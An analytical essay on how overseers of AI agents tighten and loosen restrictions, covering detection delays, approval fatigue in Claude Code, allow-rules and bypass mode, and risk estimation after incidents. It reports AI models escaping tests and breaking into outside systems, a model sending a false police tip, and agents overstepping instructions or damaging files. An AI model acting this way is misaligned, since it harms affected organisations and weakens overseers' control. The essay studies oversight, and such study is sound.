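An overseer can count her approval rules at any moment, but she can't tell from the settings page whether 50 or 65 is the right number. She has to judge that from incidents and lost work, and she goes wrong when she treats evidence from earlier settings as if it were about the present ones. If she recorded which rules were in force at the time of each incident, she would have the information she needs to avoid this mistake.

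If she already knew 50 was the right setting, she could choose it once and ignore the reports, as people do with the tap at home. So the objection holds where people have already learned the safe setting, but not for a new model.

### How long the delays are

In 2026, companies disclosed that they had taken from about two months to more than half a year to notice problems with their AI models. Anthropic discovered Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not noticed the problem themselves because their system marked the tip as spam and it never reached a detective.

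According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company found three of the break-ins on 24 July, about three months after the earliest, and notified the affected organisations three days later. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything either. Anthropic started its review because OpenAI had announced on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

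That review covered about 141,000 test records, but the search used to collect them had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. In August, while gathering records for an outside evaluator, Anthropic came across the missing set and found a fourth break-in. It had happened in January, so the record had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic first pass had picked out and found nothing else as serious.

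OpenAI's record looks similar. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company rated two of these incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards.

Late discovery also makes incidents appear to cluster. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), OpenAI made its announcement on 21 July, Anthropic on 30 July and Meta on 5 August, and reports appeared around the same time on a test at Britain's AI Security Institute and on an escape by a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Someone following the news would have seen five cases in about three weeks, but Anthropic's cases went back to April, and the fourth, which it had not yet found, to January. An overseer who dates incidents by their announcement will see and respond to a sudden rise in danger, when incidents may have been occurring at a low, steady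 rate.

Understanding an incident takes longer than finding it. On 30 July, Anthropic described its break-ins as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' own conduct, since the prompts had told the models that they had no internet access. It withdrew much of that account in its September assessment. By then it had rerun parts of the tests with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity, and it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anyone who chose restrictions based on the July account would have fixed the network settings and left the models' training alone. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in came out more than a month after the company's first announcement. Mowshowitz (2026), who covers AI weekly, complained in the commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*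 that the report contained few new details.

Building safeguards adds weeks of delay. After the July discoveries, Anthropic stopped its riskier training exercises for several weeks while it built a filter for them, and some were still on hold at the end of August. In April, an overhaul of its training system had required a freeze of about a month, during which the company flagged more than a tenth of its exercises for faults. These delays contribute less to overshooting than delays in noticing problems do, because the people in charge know what they are waiting for. Anthropic's August account lists which exercises had resumed, which were awaiting manual review and which needed a newer version of the filter, so the company was keeping track of at least some of its pending changes.

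Laws take years to put in place. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) traces the timetable of the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and it came into force in August 2024, but the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some types and August 2028 for others. Those duties are now due to start about seven years after the proposal, and their effects will take longer to show.

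By then, the technology the Act regulates will have changed. Lawmakers drafted it before AI agents were in wide use. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is on the market, that this assumption fits agents badly, and that policymakers will soon have to change their approach.

Gardhouse and colleagues call for new rules before the old ones have taken effect, but they know the timetable and record the postponement. They object that the pending rules are of the wrong kind, and waiting to see them fail would take until the end of the decade. Their advice would repeat the error from the beer game only if the new rules duplicated the pending ones.

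These cases are not a fair sample of all delays. People rarely report an incident that an engineer catches in ten minutes, so published cases make detection look slower than it usually is. The sample also leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet, which biases it in the other direction. The cases show that delays of several months occur at laboratories with far more data and staff than most overseers have, but they don't show how long the average delay is.

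### Where the delay is too short to matter

Some overseers avoid this problem entirely. The filter that Anthropic built for its tests examines each action before the agent carries it out. If the filter is too strict, tests begin to fail the same day, so engineers can see the effect of each adjustment before making the next. This is the case in the first row of the limits table, where even a full correction does no harm.

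Individual users, who see many of the results the same day, are often in the same position. If such a user keeps an agent too restricted, the cause is more likely to be fear, habit or a deliberate choice than forgotten changes.

Companies that deploy agents fall somewhere between users and regulators. TechTarget advises them to ask how quickly they could stop an agent that goes wrong. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at a hearing-aid company, told the magazine that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. Stopping the agent quickly limits that damage. But to avoid swinging between extremes, a company also needs to learn quickly whether the agent behaves better after the rules change, and being able to stop the agent doesn't provide that information.

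Discovering an incident late delays the correction but does not by itself cause overshooting. Anthropic did not know about the break-ins between January and July, so it wasn't making repeated corrections in response to them during that time. The swings in the illustration arise because the overseer still has to wait for evidence after she has begun to correct. Companies usually look harder after a shock, as Anthropic did when it went from checking samples of its records to scanning hundreds of millions and then to blocking actions as they happened. The delay may therefore shrink just when corrections begin, which neither the equation nor the beer game allows for.

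However, detection speeds up first for the kind of incident that has already happened. A model sent the false tip to the police five days before Anthropic began its first review, but the company did not find the tip until two months after that review started. The review looked at hacking tests, whereas the model had sent the tip while performing everyday tasks on web pages.

When harms are rare, overseers also need longer to learn whether a restriction works, however quickly they detect each incident. Suppose an agent causes serious damage once a year on average, and the user adds a restriction that halves the rate. If incidents are independent, she has a 61 per cent chance of a year without damage under the new rule, compared with 37 per cent under the old one, so she can learn little from one such year. It would take three years without damage before the chance of such a streak under the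 old rate fell to one in 20. Laboratories learn faster because they run so many tests, but only six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review had led to a break-in.

In the beer game, players see shortages and gluts equally quickly because both appear in the same weekly count. But an overseer of AI is likely to correct too much restriction well before she notices too little, because too much restriction interrupts work within days.

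## The case that restrictions loosen steadily until an incident resets them

Restrictions tend to loosen because overseers notice too much restriction sooner than too little. An approval prompt takes the user a few seconds each time, and each uneventful day makes it seem less necessary, until she switches it off or stops reading it. When an agent then does visible damage, she restores control at once. The level of restriction would therefore fall slowly and rise suddenly, again and again.

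### How a sawtooth arises

An overseer can produce this pattern without forgetting any pending change. Suppose again that an agent has 100 types of action, of which 50 should need approval, but that every change now takes effect immediately and the overseer hears of every incident the same day. She starts with 50 approvals and drops two after each month without a serious incident. The monthly chance of an incident is zero at 50 approvals and rises by one percentage point for each approval she drops. If no incident happens first, she is down to 34 approvals in the ninth month, but the chance of an incident by the end of that month is 53 per cent. When one happens, she restores all 50 approvals and starts again. The cycle takes nine and a half months on average.

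Faster reports would not help her, because she already learns everything immediately. She never has more than 50 approvals, so her only error is too little restriction, unlike the overseer who forgot her pending changes.

The overseer's mistake is to treat a month without incidents as evidence that a restriction is unnecessary. There would be no incidents whether the restriction was stopping every dangerous action or the agent would never have taken one.

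An approval prompt is more informative, because the user sees what the agent wanted to do. But 100 harmless requests are weak evidence against a danger that turns up once in 1,000 requests. A user who gets 100 requests a day will encounter that danger about every ten days.

Approving requests without reading them is sometimes reasonable. At ten seconds each, an overseer would need nearly three hours to read 1,000 requests. If only one is dangerous and it could cause at most an hour of rework, she saves time by not reading them. She should read them all if that one could delete a live database, but the same habit of clicking approve applies to both kinds of request.

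### Safety between accidents

The psychologist James Reason gave a well-known account of this pattern in his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*. He charted the life of an imaginary organisation, with production on one axis and protection on the other. The organisation starts with a reasonable safety margin. While nothing goes wrong, managers trade some of that margin for more output. They add protection after a minor accident, but then trade that away as well, and eventually there is a catastrophe. Reason explained that managers see production every day but have nothing to see when protection works.

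Reason's history was hypothetical, but Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, tested a similar idea on real companies. They argue that a serious error pushes managers towards safety and away from other aims, such as efficiency and innovation. Those neglected aims later draw them back. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*, the researchers studied 146 drug companies between 1997 and 2004. After a serious drug error, a company ran more extensive clinical trials and published more articles about the results, but over time it forgot the lesson. Polidoro told the magazine that the public's attention moves on and that early success in preventing another failure creates a false sense of security. Safety+Health's *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes?* also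 lists staff turnover and changes of leadership as causes.

This is the closest field evidence for a sawtooth pattern, and it comes from organisations with large safety departments and a strict regulator. But eight years is a short time to observe several cycles in one company. Outside pressure also explains part of the result, so the study can't show whether a company learned and then forgot or just tightened its procedures while people were watching.

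### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person must approve many mostly harmless requests. The best data on it come from Claude Code, because Anthropic can see how users answer its prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 per cent of prompts, and its later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97 per cent. The two figures may cover different users and different prompts, so they don't establish that the acceptance rate rose.

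Users might approve 97 per cent of requests to carry out a single action simply because that many deserve approval. According to the August post, though, users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, which makes this less likely to be the full explanation. Users evidently can refuse the agent when they consider what it proposes. But plans may also be wrong more often than single actions, or users may reject them over matters of taste.

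Anthropic tested whether people notice danger by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

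The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that reviews each action in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent, including 800 that testers had approved. It let through only six that testers had refused. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

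Approval fatigue would explain that fall, but even early in a session, testers let through about five in six dangerous commands. They may have brought a habit of clicking through prompts from earlier work, or never learned to read such prompts. Anthropic also did not report whether the dangerous prompt's timing was random. If it came late mainly for people who clicked through prompts quickly, those people may have been careless from the start.

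The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work, though knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. Anthropic was also justifying a change to its own product, since it published these figures when it made the classifier the default for most customers. Its earlier post was more reserved, calling the switch "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action, because the classifier had missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Some of those cases came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action, so people working on real systems do catch some of them.

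An independent experiment found people far more alert. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny each of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was away. The group blocked 59.6 per cent of those seven.

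Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action, whereas Anthropic's testers had to interpret commands. Yan's participants also made only 18 decisions, and more than a third of the requests were out of bounds, so they soon had reason to be suspicious. People may therefore oversee an agent well for a short time if they understand its requests and many of those requests are bad. But if agents become more reliable, bad requests will become rarer and users will have less reason to watch for them.

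### Rules that users do not take back

Tired users of Claude Code can also stop the prompts by writing allow-rules, which let the agent run certain commands without asking. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Five per cent allowed any shell command. Another 43 per cent allowed the agent to run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, because the agent can write a program to do what it could not do directly. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

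A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, which skips permission checks, and 62 per cent of users had at some time turned on that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that such choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the user trusts. One click removes every later prompt of the same kind, and nothing in ordinary work reminds the user to undo it. Restrictions therefore keep loosening even if nobody decides that the agent should have broad powers.

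For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 31.8 per cent said they watched an agent less closely after it had worked reliably several times. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Another admitted that he read nothing when he had three hours to deliver.

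The other two thirds did not report becoming less careful, and 70.1 per cent said they paid close attention to permissions. Salerno and colleagues suspect that people underreport their carelessness, which Anthropic's figures would support. But some limits seem to hold. In the survey, 61.7 per cent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1 per cent would never give it full administrative control of a machine. If people keep to those limits, an overseer's restrictions may loosen only that far. The survey can't show whether they do, because it recorded what people said on one occasion.

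It is also uncertain how far looser permissions cause incidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them (28 per cent) the user had let the agent act without asking. That share is close to the quarter of Claude Code sessions that begin in bypass mode. If the two groups were comparable, agents in bypass mode would be responsible for little more than their share of the damage. They probably aren't comparable, since the reports cover other products and include only cases that somebody chose to write up. Still, it is hard to interpret a count of incidents under loose permissions without knowing how many people use such permissions safely.

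### Whether supervision weakened or changed form

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, gives a more favourable account of the same trend. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience. Users with around ten sessions stopped the agent in 5 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), and more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent.

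Anthropic suggests that experienced users have changed how they supervise. Beginners approve each action beforehand, so they seldom need to step in later, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and intervene when something goes wrong. This fits what Dhanorkar and colleagues heard from developers, who also set rules in advance and checked results afterwards. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2 per cent said they interrupted or redirected agents as they worked, but 40.2 per cent said they sometimes let an agent run with little active monitoring.

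If Anthropic is right, approval settings would loosen over a long period while the overseer's real control stayed the same. The reasons people gave for interrupting make that doubtful. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by stopping an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Other people had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. These interruptions keep the work on course, but they give little sign that people were stopping something dangerous. An interruption may also come too late, because a command can delete a database before anyone has finished reading the command.

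The increase was small. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns pass without intervening. Anthropic acknowledged that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

The figures also don't follow the same people over time. They cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have been more trusting from the beginning, and people who quit after an early failure would have dropped out of the sample. Claude Code also required approval for every action by default, so some users may have been switching to the setting they had always wanted.

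Some of the loosening was probably sensible, because an overseer should give more freedom to an agent that makes fewer mistakes. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the sawtooth account is right only if people also keep loosening restrictions when the evidence no longer supports doing so. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands suggests that many do, because the testers approved actions they had good reason to refuse however reliable the agent was.

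A change in the form of supervision may also be hard to sustain. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about industrial automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less able the operator is to take over when it fails. Their work is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from tasks such as essay writing. If they are right, a user's approval prompts can be restored overnight after an incident, but her ability to judge what she is approving cannot. Each cycle would then start with weaker oversight than the last, even with identical settings.

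### Why people discount rare harm

Psychologists have studied a similar decline in caution with simple gambles. Erev contrasts two experiments in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*. In the first, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose once between a certain loss of 5 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. Only 20 per cent took the gamble, although the average loss was the same. People who read about a rare disaster seem to give it too much weight.

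In the second experiment, Erev and colleagues had people choose 25 times between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. At first, people took the gamble 49 per cent of the time. From the sixth round on, they saw the result of each choice. After five rounds of this feedback, they took the gamble 65 per cent of the time, having learned from experience to act as if the rare loss would not happen to them.

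Erev's explanation is that people judge from a small number of past experiences. If an event has probability p, the chance that k experiences don't include it is (1 − p)^k. For a 1-in-20 loss, this chance is more than half when k is 13 or less, so most people who draw on that few experiences will recall no loss. For a dangerous command that turns up once in 1,000 prompts, it is more than half when k is 692 or less, so a user would have to remember several days of prompts before she was more likely than not to recall a dangerous one.

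People also stop using precautions they have paid for. In the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars in Israel paid more for a radio with a front panel they could detach to deter thieves. *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions* (Plonsky, Roth and Erev, 2021) recounts that most of these drivers had stopped detaching it after only two weeks.

In their own experiment, groups of four played a game about behaviour in a pandemic, with neutral labels on the options. The reckless option earned 1 point 98 per cent of the time and lost 60 points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.22. Players chose it 91 per cent of the time, even though the instructions gave the exact odds. That figure overstates how far they neglected the rare loss, because the responsible option was safe only if all four players took it. Once anyone else was reckless, it lost 1.2 points on average, more than the reckless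 option did.

Another version of the game avoids this problem. It added an option that was worse on average than the responsible one, whatever the others did, but earned 2 points about nine times in ten. Players chose it 62 per cent of the time because they were drawn to what usually earned the most points. Skipping a prompt is attractive for the same reason, since the prompt is nearly always a waste of time.

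These findings may explain why restrictions loosen steadily and then tighten after an incident, although no one has tested this explanation on AI overseers. Users learn about their own agents from experience, which leads them to discount rare harm, but they learn about other people's disasters from descriptions, which lead them to exaggerate it. One of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. A widely reported incident could therefore make thousands of users more careful at once, and they would then become careless again one by one as their own work continued without incident.

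### What people do just after a failure

Laboratory evidence on how people react to a rare loss does not neatly fit the sawtooth pattern. In the experiments that Erev reviews, participants chose 100 times between two unmarked buttons, one safe and one risky, and saw after each choice what both had paid. They were most likely to choose the risky button three rounds after it had produced a rare, large loss, and least likely to choose it 11 to 16 rounds after. Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015) named this the wavy recency effect in *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*. An overseer who behaved the same way would loosen her restrictions briefly after an incident, as if another were unlikely so soon, and tighten them only later.

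Their explanation is that people look for patterns, thinking back to occasions when the last few results resembled the present ones and choosing what worked best then. Because large losses are rare, few earlier occasions came just after one. In Erev's example, a player in round 64 who has seen no recent loss can draw on about 44 similar occasions, but a player who has just seen one can draw on fewer than five. Most samples that small contain no second loss, so the risky button looks attractive.

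This wave may not apply to an overseer who cuts an agent off. *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (Plonsky and Erev, 2017) found that the wave follows rare losses only when people see the results of both options, including the one they didn't choose. An overseer who has banned an agent never sees what it would have done. The paper also describes the hot stove effect, in which people avoid an option after a bad result and so never find out that it has become safe. That would keep a ban in place for longer than the evidence warranted. But a user who goes back to approval prompts still sees every request and keeps learning that nearly all of them are harmless. If this reasoning is right, users will probably loosen approval prompts faster than overseers lift bans.

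Erev also notes that people act as if the odds might change in his gambles, where they are fixed, but act as if the situation were stable in Sterman's inventory tasks, where it keeps changing. Nobody has explained both results with one theory, so we can't predict from these experiments which tendency would be stronger in an overseer who faces both rare harm and long delays.

Research on trust bears more directly on the sudden tightening after an incident. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported a series of experiments on what they called algorithm aversion. Participants could bet on forecasts from a statistical model or from a person (in some experiments, themselves). Those who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore errors, were less willing to bet on it than those who had not, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. People seem to forgive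 a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's. However, the participants were choosing between two forecasters, whereas a user who gives up on an AI agent may have to do the work herself.

More recent experiments with robots show trust falling sharply and then partly recovering. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people worked with a robot on construction tasks. Their average trust score was 65.3 at the start of the first task and rose to 76.5 when the robot succeeded. It dropped to 57.0 when the robot failed and returned to 65.6 after the robot apologised and displayed a sad face. In the second task, trust fell slightly more after the failure and the apology restored less of it, about a third of the loss compared with 44 per cent the first time. *When Robots Say No* (2025) found that trust recovered in both groups of 19 people, but further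 in the group that heard the robot explain itself.

An apology and an explanation can increase people's trust in a robot without making it any safer. Trust can also grow over time without any improvement. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people came to trust a small humanoid robot more over several sessions, even though it kept making errors at the same rate. It also describes evidence that the first failure damages trust more than later ones do. If overseers react to AI agents in the same way, they would tighten restrictions less after each incident than after the one before, and their control would decline over several cycles.

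The robot studies measured how people felt in laboratory sessions, and no participants set permissions. For AI agents, the evidence of gradual loosening covers very many users, but the evidence of sudden tightening is mostly individual accounts such as Grigorev's. Anthropic's two posts on auto mode contain no figures on how many users delete their allow-rules or leave bypass mode after an agent damages their work. The company could probably find out, because it can link a user's Claude Code sessions over time and already counts these settings.

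## The case that tightening after an incident is justified or political

An overseer can be right to tighten restrictions sharply after an incident, if what she has learned about her agents justifies a much stricter rule. Or she may know that the stricter rule is excessive and adopt it anyway, because people will blame her if she does nothing.

### What one incident does to an estimate of risk

Suppose an overseer believes that her agents cause one serious incident per 1,000 agent-weeks (an agent-week is one agent working for one week). She is as confident in this as if she had watched 1,000 agent-weeks and seen one incident. Her agents then cause one incident in the next 500 agent-weeks. Combining this with her earlier belief gives two incidents in 1,500 agent-weeks, or 1.33 per 1,000, so her estimate rises by a third.

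Now suppose the model is new, and her belief has the weight of only 100 agent-weeks, in which she would expect a tenth of an incident. After the same 500 weeks and the same incident, she has 1.1 incidents in 600 agent-weeks, or 1.83 per 1,000. The less she knew beforehand, the more one incident should change her mind. The general rule is:

new estimate = (a + incidents) / (b + agent-weeks observed)

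Here b is the weight of her earlier belief, measured in agent-weeks, and a is the number of incidents she would have expected in that time. The rule assumes that incidents occur independently and at a constant rate.

These figures understate the jump, because the quiet weeks before the incident should already have lowered her estimate. If the incident came at the end of the 500 weeks, the estimate with the firmer belief had fallen to 0.67 per 1,000, and the incident doubled it. With the weaker belief, it had fallen to 0.17 per 1,000, and the incident multiplied it by 11. Even an overseer who followed the evidence perfectly would relax slowly in calm periods and tighten suddenly after an incident, so a sawtooth record doesn't show that she was careless.

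Real cases are harder, because people disagree about which past experience should count. In *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (2012), Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimated the rate of core meltdowns before and after the 2011 accident. When they treated all reactors since the 1950s as alike, adding Fukushima to the nine earlier meltdowns raised the estimated rate by only about 8 per cent. When they allowed for reactors becoming safer over the decades, the estimate more than tripled. In a third model, they also gave less weight to older evidence, so that an accident counted for about an eighth as much after ten years. The estimate then rose to 44 times its earlier value, although the researchers describe the increase as tenfold. Their 2014 article, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, again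 found a larger rise with this kind of model than with simpler ones.

The same accident can justify almost no response or a drastic one, depending on how closely the past resembles the present. Reactors stay in service for decades, whereas AI labs replace their models within months. An overseer of AI therefore has good reason to give old evidence less weight and take a new incident seriously. For the same reason, she should give that incident less weight once a new model replaces the one that caused it.

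An AI overseer should also avoid counting one cause several times. Soon after Fukushima, a French engineer and an economist argued in a newspaper that a nuclear accident in Europe within 30 years was a certainty. They divided four reactor explosions, three of them at Fukushima, by 14,000 reactor-years of experience, then multiplied by 143 European reactors and 30 years. The result was 1.22, and Escobar Rangel and Lévêque point out that this cannot be a probability. Counting Fukushima as one accident halves the figure, which then corresponds to a chance of about 46 per cent. An AI overseer would make a similar mistake by treating several break-ins from one badly isolated test environment as independent evidence.

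### When a small rise in risk justifies a complete switch

Suppose an approval costs $2 of a person's time and prevents a $5,000 loss if the action is harmful. Approval is worth requiring when the risk is above 1 in 2,500 per action. If each agent takes three such actions a week, one incident per 1,000 agent-weeks is a risk of 1 in 3,000 per action. The expected loss is $1.67, which is less than the cost of approval, so the overseer should let the agents act freely. After the incident, the estimate of 1.33 per 1,000 agent-weeks means a risk of 1 in 2,250 and an expected loss of $2.22, so she should now require approval for every such action.

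Her estimate has risen by only a third, yet her rule has gone from never requiring approval to always requiring it. Checking half the actions would be worse than checking all of them, because each unchecked action now costs more on average than a check. So a large change in a rule is not necessarily an overcorrection.

She should also be ready to change back. If nothing else goes wrong, her estimate falls below the threshold after another 167 agent-weeks, about four months for a team of ten agents. She would then drop the approvals and might restore them after the next incident. An outsider would see her repeatedly reverse herself completely, although she followed the evidence each time.

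However, the switch saves her only 22 cents per action, so she would lose almost nothing by waiting for better evidence. Even that saving depends on the person approving the actions catching every harmful one. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, people refused only 13.6 per cent of them. At that rate, approval prevents an average of $680 of loss per harmful action, and is worth its cost only if more than 1 action in 340 is harmful. The overseer would then be justified in responding to the incident, but approval prompts would be the wrong response.

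### Whether people follow the evidence

Flood insurance offers a test outside the laboratory. American homeowners decide each year whether to buy it. The price doesn't depend on whether their own home has flooded, and most communities have decades of flood records. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) found that the number of insured homeowners rose by up to 9 per cent after a flood, then declined until he could detect no effect after nine years.

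Someone who had taken 50 years of floods into account would hardly react to one more. Gallagher simulated homeowners who reasoned this way and could not reproduce the rise and fall in flood insurance take-up after a flood. A model that gave recent floods more weight fitted better. People may forget old floods, or they may move away and be replaced by newcomers who never saw one. The effect of a flood faded faster in communities with growing populations, which suggests that newcomers explain part of the decline.

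Homeowners whose own community had stayed dry also bought more insurance after a flood elsewhere in their local television market. The increase was about a third as large as in the flooded places. It was no larger when the flooded community had a flood history similar to their own, although a flood there should have been better evidence of their own risk. They seem to have reacted to the news without considering how far it applied to them. An AI overseer who reads about another company's accident could easily react the same way.

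Yet the homeowners may have ended up closer to the right decision. Economists generally think that Americans buy too little flood insurance, and Gallagher suggests that longer contracts could leave homeowners better off by keeping purchases at the level reached just after a flood. He cautions, however, that premiums for most homeowners are 30 to 40 per cent above the expected damage. Similarly, if an overseer has ignored good evidence for years, all that evidence together can support a large correction, even if the latest incident adds little to it.

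### Mistakes and incentives

Sterman distinguishes behavioural causes of instability from operational ones. Behavioural causes lie in how people think and feel, such as panic or the use of rules of thumb that ignore part of the situation. Operational causes are circumstances, such as delays, incentives and missing information, to which people may be responding rationally. For example, a shop can have good reason to order twice what it wants when its supplier is rationing goods.

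Which remedy will work depends on whether people are acting on a sensible calculation or out of fear. After Superstorm Sandy in 2012, a driver in New Jersey joined a half-mile queue for petrol with his tank three-quarters full. A limit on purchases should shorten the queue if such drivers are calculating sensibly, but if they are frightened, it may convince more people that petrol is scarce and lengthen the queue. Sterman adds that any real situation may involve both calculation and fear.

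A screen that lists pending changes would help an overseer who has forgotten them, but not an official who knows what is pending and has reasons to add more. Suppose the risk stays at 1 in 3,000, where approvals aren't worth their cost. The official who sets the rule would be blamed for an incident, so she treats a $5,000 loss as if it were $50,000. For her, approval is worthwhile at any risk above 1 in 25,000, and she requires it while people are still talking about the last incident. Once they lose interest and the staff complain about delays, she weighs the loss at $5,000 again and drops the rule, though her estimate of the risk never changed.

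Elections can have the same effect. If one party values preventing the loss at $5,000 and its rival values it at $8,000, they can agree that the risk is 1 in 3,000 and still disagree on the rule. The rival's threshold is 1 in 4,000, so it would require approvals at that risk, while the other party wouldn't. The rule then changes whenever power changes hands. A lawmaker may also, like the shop, propose more restriction than she wants because she expects lobbyists to bargain it down. If they fail, the result is stricter than anyone intended.

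But people swing even without political pressure. The beer game's players had no voters to satisfy and could win money by keeping costs low, yet their orders still rose and collapsed. The game doesn't show how much politics adds to swings in government, where officials can forget pending changes and fear blame at the same time.

### Over-reaction and sudden change in public policy

The political scientist Moshe Maor uses the term policy over-reaction for policies whose harms to society, real or perceived, outweigh their benefits. He distinguishes over-reaction by error, as when an official misjudges a threat, from over-reaction by choice, as when an official goes too far on purpose to calm the public. The term is therefore broader than overcorrection, which concerns only whether the evidence supported the size of the change. It is also hard to apply, since both kinds of official will say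 in public that their response was proportionate.

Other political scientists use the term punctuated equilibrium for a pattern in which policy barely moves for years and then changes a great deal at once. In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) looked at yearly percentage changes in categories of American federal spending, adjusted for inflation, from 1947 to 2003. They found more tiny changes and more huge ones than a bell curve would have.

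Jones and Baumgartner blame limited attention. They argue that officials fix on one sign of trouble and neglect the rest until they can no longer ignore them, "continually underadjusting and then overcorrecting in an erratic path". If officials weighed many signs together, their decisions should roughly follow a bell curve, because sums of many independent influences tend to do so. The researchers illustrated this by adding up five sets of random numbers, none of which followed a bell curve. The totals came close to a bell curve when the sets had equal weight, but included too many tiny and huge values to fit one when a single set received 80 per cent of the weight.

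Institutions can exaggerate swings in restriction. A law needs the agreement of many people, so a weak signal changes nothing, while a strong one may win over former opponents and lead to a bigger change than it warrants. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, found that this friction increases at later stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. If AI policy works the same way, speeches and hearings will follow events fairly closely, while laws will stay the same and then change abruptly.

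Jones and Baumgartner go too far in concluding that outside events alone cannot explain the budget record. A single event such as a war can outweigh everything else that year, and a huge change may then be the right response. They also pooled many programmes, and a mixture of steady and volatile programmes has more tiny and huge changes than a single bell curve predicts, even if each programme follows its own bell curve. Most importantly for swings, they counted the changes without regard to their order, so their data show that spending changes suddenly, but not whether huge cuts tend to follow huge increases.

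### Whether rules ever loosen

The economist Robin Hanson argued, in a passage Econlib (2010) quoted approvingly, that if governments tighten rules after disasters but never loosen them in calm periods, "then you have a regulation ratchet: it only moves one way". He added that people who want rules to work like this might as well adopt the strictest ones now, since that is where they will end up. The earlier example supports his complaint, because 500 quiet agent-weeks should have lowered the firmer estimate by a third. An overseer who counts only the incidents will overestimate how dangerous her agents are. But Hanson's argument is weaker where the rules themselves prevented incidents.

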